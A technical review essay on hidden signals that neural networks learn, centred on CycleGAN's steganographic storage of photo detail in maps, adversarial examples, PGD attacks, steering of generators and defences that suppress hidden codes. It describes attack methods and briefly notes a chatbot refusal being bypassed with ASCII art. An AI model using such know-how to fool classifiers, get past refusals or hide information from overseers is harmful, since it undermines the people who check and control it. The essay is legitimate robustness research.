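# Hidden encodings learned by neural networks and their use in adversarial manipulation

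## Hidden encodings, adversarial examples and the question that joins them

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs score well on some objective. Engineers choose the objective and the training data, but not how the trained network represents what it has learned. As a result, networks sometimes store information in signals that people cannot see or cannot read, and nearly all networks give wrong answers when someone makes a very small, carefully chosen change to the input.

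CycleGAN translates images from one style to another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that it hides detail from the photograph in the map as a faint pattern, and argued that this makes it especially vulnerable to adversarial attack. Hidden encodings might then be a general source of vulnerability in neural networks. Alternatively, the vulnerability and the unreadability of the encodings might have a common underlying cause, or CycleGAN might just be an odd case.

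### Covert encodings

A covert encoding is information that a network has learned to store and read in a form people do not notice or cannot interpret. The carrier that holds it can be an image, a text or the network's own activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). The decoder that reads it is a network or part of one. A covert encoding needs both, so a faint texture that no network responds to does not count as one.

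Some of these codes emerge during training without anyone designing them. CycleGAN's objective rewards rebuilding the photograph from the map, and hiding a signal in the map is an easy way to do that.

Engineers create other codes deliberately. In deep steganography, they train two networks together, an encoder that hides a message in an image and a decoder that recovers it. *Ninja Codes* (2025), a paper on inconspicuous markers for camera tracking, describes two well-known systems of this kind, HiDDeN and StegaStamp, whose output is nearly indistinguishable from an untouched image. The engineers may not be able to explain how the pattern works, but they know it is there and have the decoder. They can also train the code to survive tampering, whereas a code that a network invents on its own is only as robust as its training happened to make it.

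Illegible internal representations are a separate case. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit of an image classifier with those that most strongly activate a random combination of units. Both sets looked equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units, which undermines attempts to interpret a network one unit at a time. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, makes interpretation even harder. Later layers do use these activations, so the definition of a covert encoding can be stretched to include them. But they send no message and are not concealed inside an object that is supposed to look like something else, so a finding about codes in images does not apply to them without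 further argument.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces them to work on simple linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Szegedy and colleagues coined the name, and made the image classifier AlexNet label assorted pictures as ostriches. The average change to pixel values was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

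Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the definition in its current form. Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$. The altered input $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, allows an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most 8 steps out of 255. The requirement that a person would still give the original answer is hard to write down, so the budget stands in for it. This works badly for text,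 because there is no small step from one word to another. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the user draws the same word in ASCII art.

Most attacks find $\delta$ by running the machinery of training in an unusual direction. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the benchmark:

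$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction, uses the projection $\Pi$ to bring the total change back within $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left, and repeats the step, often dozens of times. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore think that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though they concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

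These changes are dangerous because they are optimised. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Optimised changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Noise sensitivity, meaning how much an output changes under small random changes to the input, is therefore different from vulnerability to attack. An experimenter who adds random noise to a hidden code and finds that the output degrades badly has measured noise sensitivity, but has learned little about what an attacker could do.

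### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

The definition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the answer in advance, so the condition becomes $f(x') = y_{\text{target}}$. To adapt PGD, the attacker computes the loss with the target label instead of the correct one and takes steps that decrease the loss.

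For networks that produce images, speech or text, the corresponding distinction is between disruption, which spoils the output, and steering, which makes the model produce an output the attacker chose. Steering is usually a far stronger result than a targeted attack on a classifier. A targeted attack on a ten-class classifier selects one of ten outcomes, whereas steering an image generator dictates a whole picture. In one case that NIST collects, two researchers steered a speech recognition system. Given an existing clip, they could produce very similar audio that the system transcribed as any text they chose.

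Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks can still be practical, since NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per attack. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

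An attacker without full access to a model can also rely on transfer, in which an attack built on one model succeeds on another. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the real target. In the first measurements of transfer, Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to another with narrower layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors. Transfer also provides evidence about hidden codes. If only one encoder and its decoder use a code, an attack that exploits it should mostly fail on other models. An attack that works on independently trained networks probably exploits something they share, such as regularities in the data.

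### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed change to each training input, usually by PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed inputs. Their best CIFAR-10 network in 2017 classified 46% of images correctly under white-box attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust model on the standard CIFAR-10 leaderboard under a stronger set of attacks, so the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images.

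The robust model is also less accurate on unaltered images, at 93.6% against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Across the four leaderboards that Bunzel examined, robust models trailed undefended ones of the same or similar architecture by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. The gap suggests that adversarial training removes something the network was using. Much of the dispute is about whether what it removes is also what people find unreadable.

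### Three questions

For any given covert encoding there are three things to find out:

1. Does the encoding give an attacker a handle?
2. Does removing it make the model harder to attack?
3. Do the model's weak robustness and its poor transparency have the same cause?

A successful attack does not by itself show that a hidden code gives attackers a way to manipulate a network, because they can fool almost any network, with or without such a code. The evidence has to connect the attack to the code, for example by showing that the perturbation imitates the hidden signal, or that attackers need a smaller perturbation to fool a network with the code than a comparable network without it. Steering the network toward a chosen output is stronger evidence than disrupting it, since a fragile code is easy to break by accident.

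Tests that remove a hidden code can mislead, because the modified model may resist the old attack but remain vulnerable to a new one designed for the modified model. NIST describes how one team circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each, and how other defences had made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. Removing the code can also lower a network's accuracy or capacity, in which case a change in how easily the network can be attacked may be unrelated to the code.

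The last question is whether adversarial vulnerability and illegibility to people arise from the same property of a model or its training, a claim one can call the common-cause hypothesis. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for something like it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, and that this reliance makes the classifiers both easy to attack and hard to explain faithfully. They add in a footnote that vulnerability may also have other sources.

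### Why a handle does not prove a common cause

Suppose an attacker can exploit CycleGAN's hidden encoding, and removing the encoding removes the weakness. This would explain why CycleGAN is vulnerable, but not why a classifier that hides no message is vulnerable, or why its internals are hard to interpret. Even with the encoding removed, the rest of CycleGAN could remain as hard to interpret as before.

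A model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its computation is easy to inspect. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a linear digit classifier with no hidden layers. It uses only one weight per pixel for each digit, so anyone can print the weights as ten pictures. Reducing its accuracy to zero took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, complained that people treated adversarial examples as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers have the same problem.

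A defender of the common-cause hypothesis can reply that "transparent" may mean either that people can follow the computation or that the computation uses cues people recognise. The linear classifier counts against the hypothesis only in the first sense, since one can inspect every step and still find that it relies on pixel patterns no person would use.

The latter sense also has a problem. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The near-chance result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two classifiers give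 opposite answers on every such image and their average agreement with people therefore has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training evidently does not give a model human categories, though a model could in principle use unfamiliar categories and still be readable.

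### Why correlation across models cannot settle it

Robustness and interpretability often go together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reviews many findings that adversarially trained networks learn more interpretable features, and that several techniques meant to improve interpretability also improve robustness. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), a music model built to be interpretable held up under attack much more like adversarially trained networks than like ordinary ones.

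*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes its model's robustness to the model's interpretability, but the interpretability analysis compares only three models. One of its measures of interpretability is the number of attack steps needed to reduce accuracy to 40%, so a model that resists attack scores as interpretable on that measure by definition.

Better measurements would still not settle whether reduced superposition causes robustness or the reverse. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) finds that adversarial training in small artificial networks first discards fragile features, which leaves the remaining ones less crowded. On this account, reduced superposition is a by-product of the training and need not be what makes the network robust.

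The direction of the correlation also varies. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of features a network represents when the task was hard or the network was small, and increased it when the task was easy and the network had ample capacity. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that robust features are often more interpretable in image classification, but that this does not hold for some other kinds of data.

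To test whether attackability and legibility share a cause, an experimenter would have to change the suspected cause, hold the rest fixed as far as possible, and see whether both change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied superposition directly in toy networks and saw robustness change, but they had no way to do this in a real image classifier. CycleGAN is easier to test this way because the suspected cause is a term in its training objective, which an experimenter can rewrite.

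## CycleGAN: aerial photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN consists of two generative adversarial networks (GANs) that train together. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Each round of training first improves the discriminator's ability to distinguish real images from generated ones, then uses its gradient to change the generator so that the discriminator more often classifies generated images as real. In theory the contest ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest, not to adversarial examples.

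The original GAN generator starts from random noise, whereas CycleGAN's generators start from an image. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN for tasks where nobody has matched pairs, so it needs only a pile of photographs and a separate pile of maps. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, the generator $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and the generator $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Each has its own discriminator. For $F$ the contest is

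$$\min_F \max_{D_Y} \; \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log D_Y(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1 - D_Y(F(x))\right)\right],$$

where $D_Y$ gives the probability that a map is real.

This makes the output of $F$ look like a map, but not necessarily a map of the right place. $F$ could give every photograph the map of some other location and still score perfectly. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues added the cycle-consistency loss:

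$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\|G(F(x)) - x\|_1\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\|F(G(y)) - y\|_1\right]$$

CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss has two terms. The first is the sum of the pixel differences between a photograph and the version produced by translating it into a map and back. The second is the same sum for a map translated into a photograph and back. The full training loss is the two adversarial losses plus 10 times the cycle-consistency loss.

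### Why the objective rewards hiding

The cycle loss is designed as if photographs and maps corresponded one to one, but many photographs, differing in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, fit the same map. If $F$ produced the same map for two such photographs, $G$ would return the same picture for both, because it always gives the same output for the same input, and at least one reconstruction would be wrong. To keep the loss low, $F$ has to give the two photographs different maps.

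The discriminator penalises visible differences from real maps, such as trees and roof colours. Faint differences are much harder for it to detect, partly because it is never given a real and a generated map of the same place. Faint differences can also store about 24 kilobytes in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, if each of its 196,608 colour values is moved up or down by a single level.

Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that reconstructions were often close to the originals, even for maps and aerial photographs, where the photographs contain far more detail than the maps. They did not investigate where the detail was stored.

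The mismatch in detail may not fully explain the hidden signal. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) also reported one in a one-to-one task, in which CycleGAN translated one computer-generated actor into another performing the same actions against the same background. Hiding information may be easier to learn than the intended translation, even when the task doesn't require hiding any.

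### The hidden signal

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN for 500 passes through about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then used it to translate photographs that were not in the training set into maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, but when $G$ rebuilt the photograph from that map, the dots reappeared in exactly the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and on other datasets.

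When they amplified local contrast in the generated map, areas that had looked blank turned out to be full of fine texture. A real map given the same treatment did not show this extra texture. To find out how $G$ used it, they added Gaussian noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\|G(F(x)+z) - G(F(x))\|_1\right]$$

Averaged over 50 photographs, $V$ was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise had very little effect. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph is in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the roads and blocks that people see.

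Noise can show that the signal is fragile, but not how it represents anything. For that they edited a photograph of a grass field, adding a tree in one place to make $x'$ and in another place to make $x''$. Each edit changed the generated map slightly, by $\Delta' = F(x') - F(x)$ and $\Delta'' = F(x'') - F(x)$. They added both changes to the original map and gave the result to $G$, which produced a field with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. This is what one would expect if $G$ is approximately linear for changes this small:

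$$G(F(x) + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx G(F(x)) + J\Delta' + J\Delta''$$

Here $J$ is the derivative of $G$ at the original map. Scaling either change up or down also scaled its effect roughly in proportion.

The change in the map spread far beyond the tree, although $G$ still drew the tree when only the nearby part of the change was kept. Adding $\Delta'$ to an entirely different map did not always produce a tree, and sometimes produced artefacts. An attacker therefore can't paste one fixed "tree" pattern onto any map, and has to compute a new pattern for each one.

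### Producing a chosen photograph from almost any map

Chu and colleagues did that computation by gradient descent. They chose a target photograph $x^*$, started from an arbitrary map $y_0$, and adjusted the map to solve

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|G(y) - x^*\|.$$

The resulting map looked identical to the starting map, but $G$ turned it into the target photograph. They report that adding a faint signal to virtually any starting map is enough to do this. This is steering, and it requires white-box access to $G$.

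The published demonstration uses only one target photograph and two starting maps, and it does not report a success rate or measure the size of the added signal. Nothing in the optimisation formula keeps $y^*$ close to $y_0$, yet it stayed close, which means that good solutions lie near the starting point.

If the cycle works, some map must decode to $x^*$, because $F(x^*)$ does. The attack goes further by finding one that looks like a map of somewhere else, so the faint signal must override the visible roads and buildings. This fits well with a decoder that reads mostly the faint signal. But it is unclear how much the attack depends on the hidden code, because the authors did not measure whether the optimised signal resembles the one $F$ writes, or whether it survives JPEG compression. If it relies on the same fine texture, a single JPEG save would probably stop the simplest version of the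 attack.

Chu and colleagues attribute the ease of the attack to the cycle loss. Minimizing its first term requires a map that makes $G$ output a particular photograph. This is nearly the same problem as the attack, so training $F$ in effect trains it to attack $G$. They describe $G$ as cooperating, because training also adjusts $G$ to reduce the same loss, which makes it easier to attack.

Adversarial training, by contrast, sets its two optimisers against each other:

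$$\underbrace{\min_\theta \max_\delta}_{\text{adversarial training}} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \underbrace{\min_G \min_F}_{\text{cycle loss}}$$

In CycleGAN both optimisers push the loss down, so nothing in this term discourages $G$ from responding to tiny patterns.

As evidence, Chu and colleagues report that the perturbation needed for a convincing attack shrinks as training proceeds, but I would expect some shrinkage anyway.

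An untrained generator cannot produce a convincing photograph from any map, so the required perturbation starts out large, with or without a cycle loss.

### How much G has to amplify

The following bound is a derivation made here and does not come from Chu and colleagues. Take two maps, $y_1$ and $y_2$, that differ by at most $e$, and let the photographs that $G$ makes from them differ by $A$. Measure both differences the same way, for instance as the root-mean-square change per colour value. Moving in a straight line from $y_1$ to $y_2$, the output has to change by $A$ in total while the input changes by at most $e$. Somewhere along that line, $G$ must therefore multiply changes in that direction by at least

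$$\text{gain} \ge \frac{A}{e}.$$

If the maps differ by 3 levels and the photographs by 60, the gain is at least 20. These numbers are illustrative.

The cycle loss makes $G$ sensitive to small differences between maps. Suppose two real photographs differ by 60 levels, their generated maps differ by 3, and $G$ rebuilds each photograph with an error of at most 5. The rebuilt photographs then differ by at least $60 - 5 - 5 = 50$ levels, so the gain is at least 50/3, or about 17. This minimum rises if $G$ rebuilds the photographs more accurately or if the detail is hidden in smaller differences between the maps. Any decoder that recovers vivid detail from a faint signal must be sensitive to that signal, however it is trained.

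But the bound concerns only one direction, between two particular maps, so it does not show that every output is reachable. A generator could satisfy it by switching one roof between black and white in response to one faint change and ignoring all others. An attacker could then control only that roof. To produce an arbitrary photograph, the generator must amplify faint changes in many directions, and their effects must combine into the desired picture.

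The noise experiment provides evidence for the first of these requirements. Random noise spreads over all 196,608 directions of a 256-by-256 colour image, so very little of it falls along any single one. If $G$ had a gain of 20 in one direction and zero in the rest, noise of 3 levels would change the photograph by about 0.14 levels. The large changes that Chu and colleagues saw imply that $G$ amplifies many directions. The tree test and the optimisation provide the evidence on whether these directions combine into a chosen photograph.

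### The comparison with variational autoencoders

Chu and colleagues also claim that CycleGAN is especially vulnerable, and that the cause is the cycle loss together with the difference in detail between photographs and maps. Testing either claim requires a comparison with a generator trained without the cycle loss, which they did not train. Instead they cite two earlier studies of variational autoencoders (VAEs) and say that the same attack on VAEs requires noticeable changes to the input.

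A VAE compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to make VAEs output a different picture from the one they received, using handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. Optimising the output directly, as Chu and colleagues later did, only blurred it. Matching the latent code to the target's worked better, but getting closer to the target still required roughly proportionally more distortion of the input. They judged autoencoders much more robust than classifiers.

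Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, got the output attack to work. It did about as well as the latent attack on handwritten digits and better on small pictures of faces. It mostly failed on house numbers, where about 5 of 100 outputs could pass for the target digit, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. The output attack changed colour values by an average of 0.131 on handwritten digits and 0.081 on faces, or about 33 and 21 levels out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size hardly affected the reconstructed digits, unlike with CycleGAN.

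The VAE attacks needed larger changes, but the comparison is weak evidence about the cycle loss. The VAEs worked on much smaller images, where each pixel has to contribute more to the attack. VAE training also adds random noise to the latent code, which makes the decoder less sensitive to small changes, while CycleGAN passes its maps from $F$ to $G$ without noise.

The attacker also alters the original image in a VAE, so the perturbation has to pass through the encoder, whereas in CycleGAN the attacker alters the map, which is the code itself and goes directly to the decoder. A small change to the VAE's latent code would be a closer equivalent. VAEs also have a reconstruction loss, so comparing them with CycleGAN cannot isolate the effect of that loss. Kos and colleagues concluded that VAEs are vulnerable and that adversarial examples are probably a general feature of current networks.

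### The missing control

To test the claim, researchers could train $G$ on the same maps with and without the cycle loss, run the same optimisation on both versions, and compare the smallest perturbations that produce the same target photographs. Several groups have come close to running this experiment.

In 2017, Zhu and colleagues trained a network that could have served as an imperfect control, but they scored it only for translation quality. To check that each part of their objective was useful, they trained a version with the adversarial losses alone on street scenes and their label maps, which colour each pixel by the type of object. The photo-to-label generator collapsed and drew the same label map for every photograph. The label-to-photo generator, which corresponds to $G$ and would have been the control, did better. When a separate network labelled its photographs, the labels matched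 the original map on 51% of pixels, against 52% for the full CycleGAN, though the gap was wider when every class counted equally (11% against 17%).

Bashkirova and colleagues measured noise sensitivity in CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT, all trained with a cycle loss. They also ran the original MUNIT, which has no explicit cycle loss, but compared only how its translations looked. They gave no noise score for pix2pix either, which learns from matched pairs. Their scores cast some doubt on the idea that CycleGAN is unusual. It was the most sensitive of the three on video-game street scenes but the least sensitive on aerial photographs and maps, where it scored 251, compared with 528 for UNIT and 687 for MUNIT.

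*Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) compares attacks on several image translators using the same perturbation budget. A single gradient step visibly spoiled 96% of outputs from pix2pixHD, which learns from matched pairs, but only 21% to 22% of those from CycleGAN. Twenty steps spoiled 100% for both. However, the models performed different tasks (street scenes for pix2pixHD, horses and Monet paintings for CycleGAN), and the attacks aimed to disrupt the outputs rather than steer them. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the cycle loss makes a model more vulnerable, but it gives no sign that CycleGAN is especially easy to attack.

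Nobody appears to have run the control since, but later work repeats the claim. *StegoGAN* (2024) cites earlier work to say that this kind of hiding makes the model more vulnerable. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that Chu and colleagues "demonstrated" that the cycle loss makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable. Neither adds a new test. Chu and colleagues showed only that one CycleGAN is vulnerable, and gave a plausible mechanism.

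### Realistic detail may require amplification anyway

A rival explanation for the sensitivity of $G$ does not involve hidden messages. A map does not specify roof colours or tree positions, but a realistic photograph has to show particular ones. Since $G$ has no source of randomness, it can vary these details only in response to differences between maps, including very small ones.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, turned this intuition into a theorem. It covers any network that restores lost detail and always gives the same output for the same input. Let $K$ be the network's Lipschitz constant, meaning the largest factor by which it can amplify a difference between two inputs. Let $W$ measure how far its input-output pairs are, statistically, from real pairs of degraded and original images. Then

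$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants. As the outputs become more realistic and more consistent with the inputs, $W$ approaches zero and the required amplification grows without limit. The training method makes no difference.

Their experiments used networks trained without a cycle loss to enlarge small images. Changing each input pixel by at most one grey level generally altered the output more in networks whose outputs were more realistic and consistent. The main plots omit the networks that fell far from this trend, but an appendix includes them.

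They also steered a face restorer called GFPGAN. After they perturbed 1,000 blurry faces to make the restored versions look female, a separate classifier labelled 72.2% of the outputs female, up from 63.3%. They then trained another network on the same data to minimise only pixel error, a method that produces blurry but stable faces. The same attack on this network lowered the share labelled female from 59.1% to 56.9%.

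If this carries over to maps, requiring realistic photographs would make $G$ sensitive even without a cycle loss. But this may not carry over fully, because Ohayon and colleagues did not test image translation. The theorem also requires photographs that match their maps, and little would force $G$ to produce them without the cycle loss.

The theorem also leaves part of the CycleGAN result unexplained. It predicts that small changes will move $G$ between photographs that fit the visible map but have different trees or roofs. But Chu and colleagues made $G$ produce a photograph from a map unrelated to it. A decoder that reads a hidden code and largely ignores the visible map explains this much better, so the code probably gives an attacker an advantage beyond what the theorem predicts. The experiment used two starting maps and no control, so it is hard to say how large that advantage is.

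Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where $F$ could store the missing detail openly. They suggested this as a remedy that would also test their explanation, but did not try it. *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* (2019) describes a similar auxiliary variable, which carries the information missing from the simpler image. Invisible disturbances to the translated image left ordinary CycleGAN's reconstructions spotted and striped, while the version with the auxiliary variable remained stable. This supports the view that the fragility comes from forcing detail into an image that has no visible place for it. However, the disturbances were not optimised towards a target, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could still steer the modified network.

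## What happened when the hidden signal in image translation was suppressed

The auxiliary variable stored the missing detail separately. Bashkirova and colleagues instead changed CycleGAN's training to make a hidden signal less useful. Their study is probably the closest published experiment to removing a covert encoding from a network and checking whether the network becomes less fragile.

The hiding has been called a "self-adversarial attack" because one generator in effect attacks the other. In one example, CycleGAN translated a frame from a driving game into a label map and coloured a car partly as building and partly as tree. The other generator still rebuilt the car perfectly, so the cycle loss was low even though the label map was wrong, and it provided little training signal to correct the mistake.

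### Two defences

Ordinary adversarial training would need the hidden pattern on its own, and Bashkirova and colleagues saw no way to separate it from the rest of the map. Their first defence adds random noise $z$ to the map before $G$ rebuilds the photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\|G(F(x)+z) - x\|_1\right]$$

Noise about as strong as the hidden pattern scrambles it, so writing the pattern helps $F$ less. On the two main datasets, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.06, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256. This level was chosen because it was the lowest that made the reconstructions lose details a map cannot show, such as road texture.

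The second defence is an extra "guess" discriminator. Unlike the usual discriminators, it receives two versions of the same scene, the original photograph and its reconstruction, in random order, and is trained to identify the reconstruction. The generators are trained to fool it.

It is not obvious why this should discourage hiding information. A perfect reconstruction would fool the guess discriminator completely, and a hidden code is a good way to produce one.

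### Measuring hidden information and noise sensitivity

Nobody can extract the hidden pattern directly, so Bashkirova and colleagues measured how much the reconstruction depends on it. Real maps use only a few colours. They replaced each pixel of the generated map with the nearest colour in that palette, an operation written here as $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$, and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. In the notation used above, their score for reconstruction honesty is

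$$RH = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|G(\lfloor F(x_i)\rfloor) - x_i\| - \|G(F(x_i)) - x_i\|\Big).$$

Despite the name, a high score is bad, because it means that $G$ relies on slight colour differences that the rounding erased. A score near zero means that rounding made no difference.

The score for noise sensitivity is similar to the measurement by Chu and colleagues. For each noise level $\sigma$,

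$$SN(\sigma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|G(F(x_i)+z_i) - G(F(x_i))\|^2, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The final SN is the area under this curve from $\sigma = 0$ to $\sigma = 0.2$.

The GTA dataset pairs frames from a driving video game with label maps, and the Google Maps dataset pairs aerial photographs with maps. The models did not use these pairings in training. The rows that combine both defences come from the published conference version of Bashkirova and colleagues' paper.

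| Dataset | Model | RH | SN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 |
| GTA | CycleGAN + noise | 9.2 | 94 |
| GTA | CycleGAN + guess | 11.4 | 213 |
| GTA | CycleGAN + both | 6.1 | 151 |
| GTA | UNIT | 6.4 | 362 |
| GTA | MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 | 245 |
| Google Maps | CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 |
| Google Maps | CycleGAN + noise | 12.3 | 222 |
| Google Maps | CycleGAN + guess | 7.5 | 235 |
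| Google Maps | CycleGAN + both | −0.45 | 238 |
| Google Maps | UNIT | 19.6 | 528 |
| Google Maps | MUNIT with cycle loss | 21.4 | 687 |

### Hidden information and noise sensitivity can come apart

On the GTA data, the noise defence cut RH by two thirds and SN by almost four fifths. Alone, this result would suggest that the hidden code caused the sensitivity and that removing the code would fix it.

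The Google Maps results do not fit that account. The guess defence cut RH from 21.8 to 7.5, but SN fell only from 251 to 235. With both defences, rounding the map to its palette no longer hurt the reconstruction, yet SN was still 238, about 5% below the undefended model's. Comparisons between architectures do not seem to fit it either. On Google Maps, CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT have nearly equal RH, but MUNIT's SN is 2.7 times CycleGAN's. On GTA, MUNIT has the lowest RH of any model but is still much more sensitive to noise than CycleGAN with the noise defence.

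One possible reason is that a generator that draws realistic photographs from maps has to amplify small differences in its input anyway, as a theorem by Ohayon and colleagues suggests. Removing the hidden code would then leave much of the sensitivity in place.

The problem could also lie in the metrics. On the GTA data, the undefended models' reconstruction error rose steeply with the noise and levelled off at a $\sigma$ of about 0.08, so more than half of the noise range that SN covers is above that point. If the Google Maps curves have a similar shape, a defended model could tolerate noise of 3 levels much better than an undefended one and still get almost the same SN.

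RH, by contrast, can miss hidden information. Rounding erases slight colour differences, but a network could also store information in the outlines of coloured regions or in stray pixels of a legitimate colour, which would survive rounding. This may have happened with UNIT and MUNIT. Bashkirova and colleagues report that all three methods reconstructed the input almost perfectly, however bad the translation was. If a wrong label map yields a near-perfect frame, and rounding the map's colours barely changes that frame, the map probably still holds the information in a form that rounding does not remove. The RH scores are also imprecise. UNIT's score on GTA is 6.4, with a reported spread of 11.7.

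### The defended models also had a weaker cycle loss

Most of the defended models also used different cycle-loss weights from the baseline. The undefended CycleGAN gave both halves of the cycle loss a weight of 10. On GTA, the noise-defended model used weights of 5 and 3, and the guess-defended model used 1.5 and 1. On Google Maps, the guess-defended model used 1 and 2.

The cycle loss rewards hiding, so reducing its weight might lower RH without any defence. Bashkirova and colleagues trained an undefended CycleGAN with smaller weights on GTA and say that its translations were unreliable, but they give no RH or SN for it. The smaller weights may therefore account for much of the largest improvements in the table, especially those for the guess defence, since it is unclear why that defence should work.

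The Google Maps test of the noise defence is a fair comparison because both models used weights of 10. With the defence, RH fell by 44% and SN by 12%. This is reasonable evidence that noise suppresses part of the hidden code, but much weaker evidence that suppressing the code makes $G$ stable.

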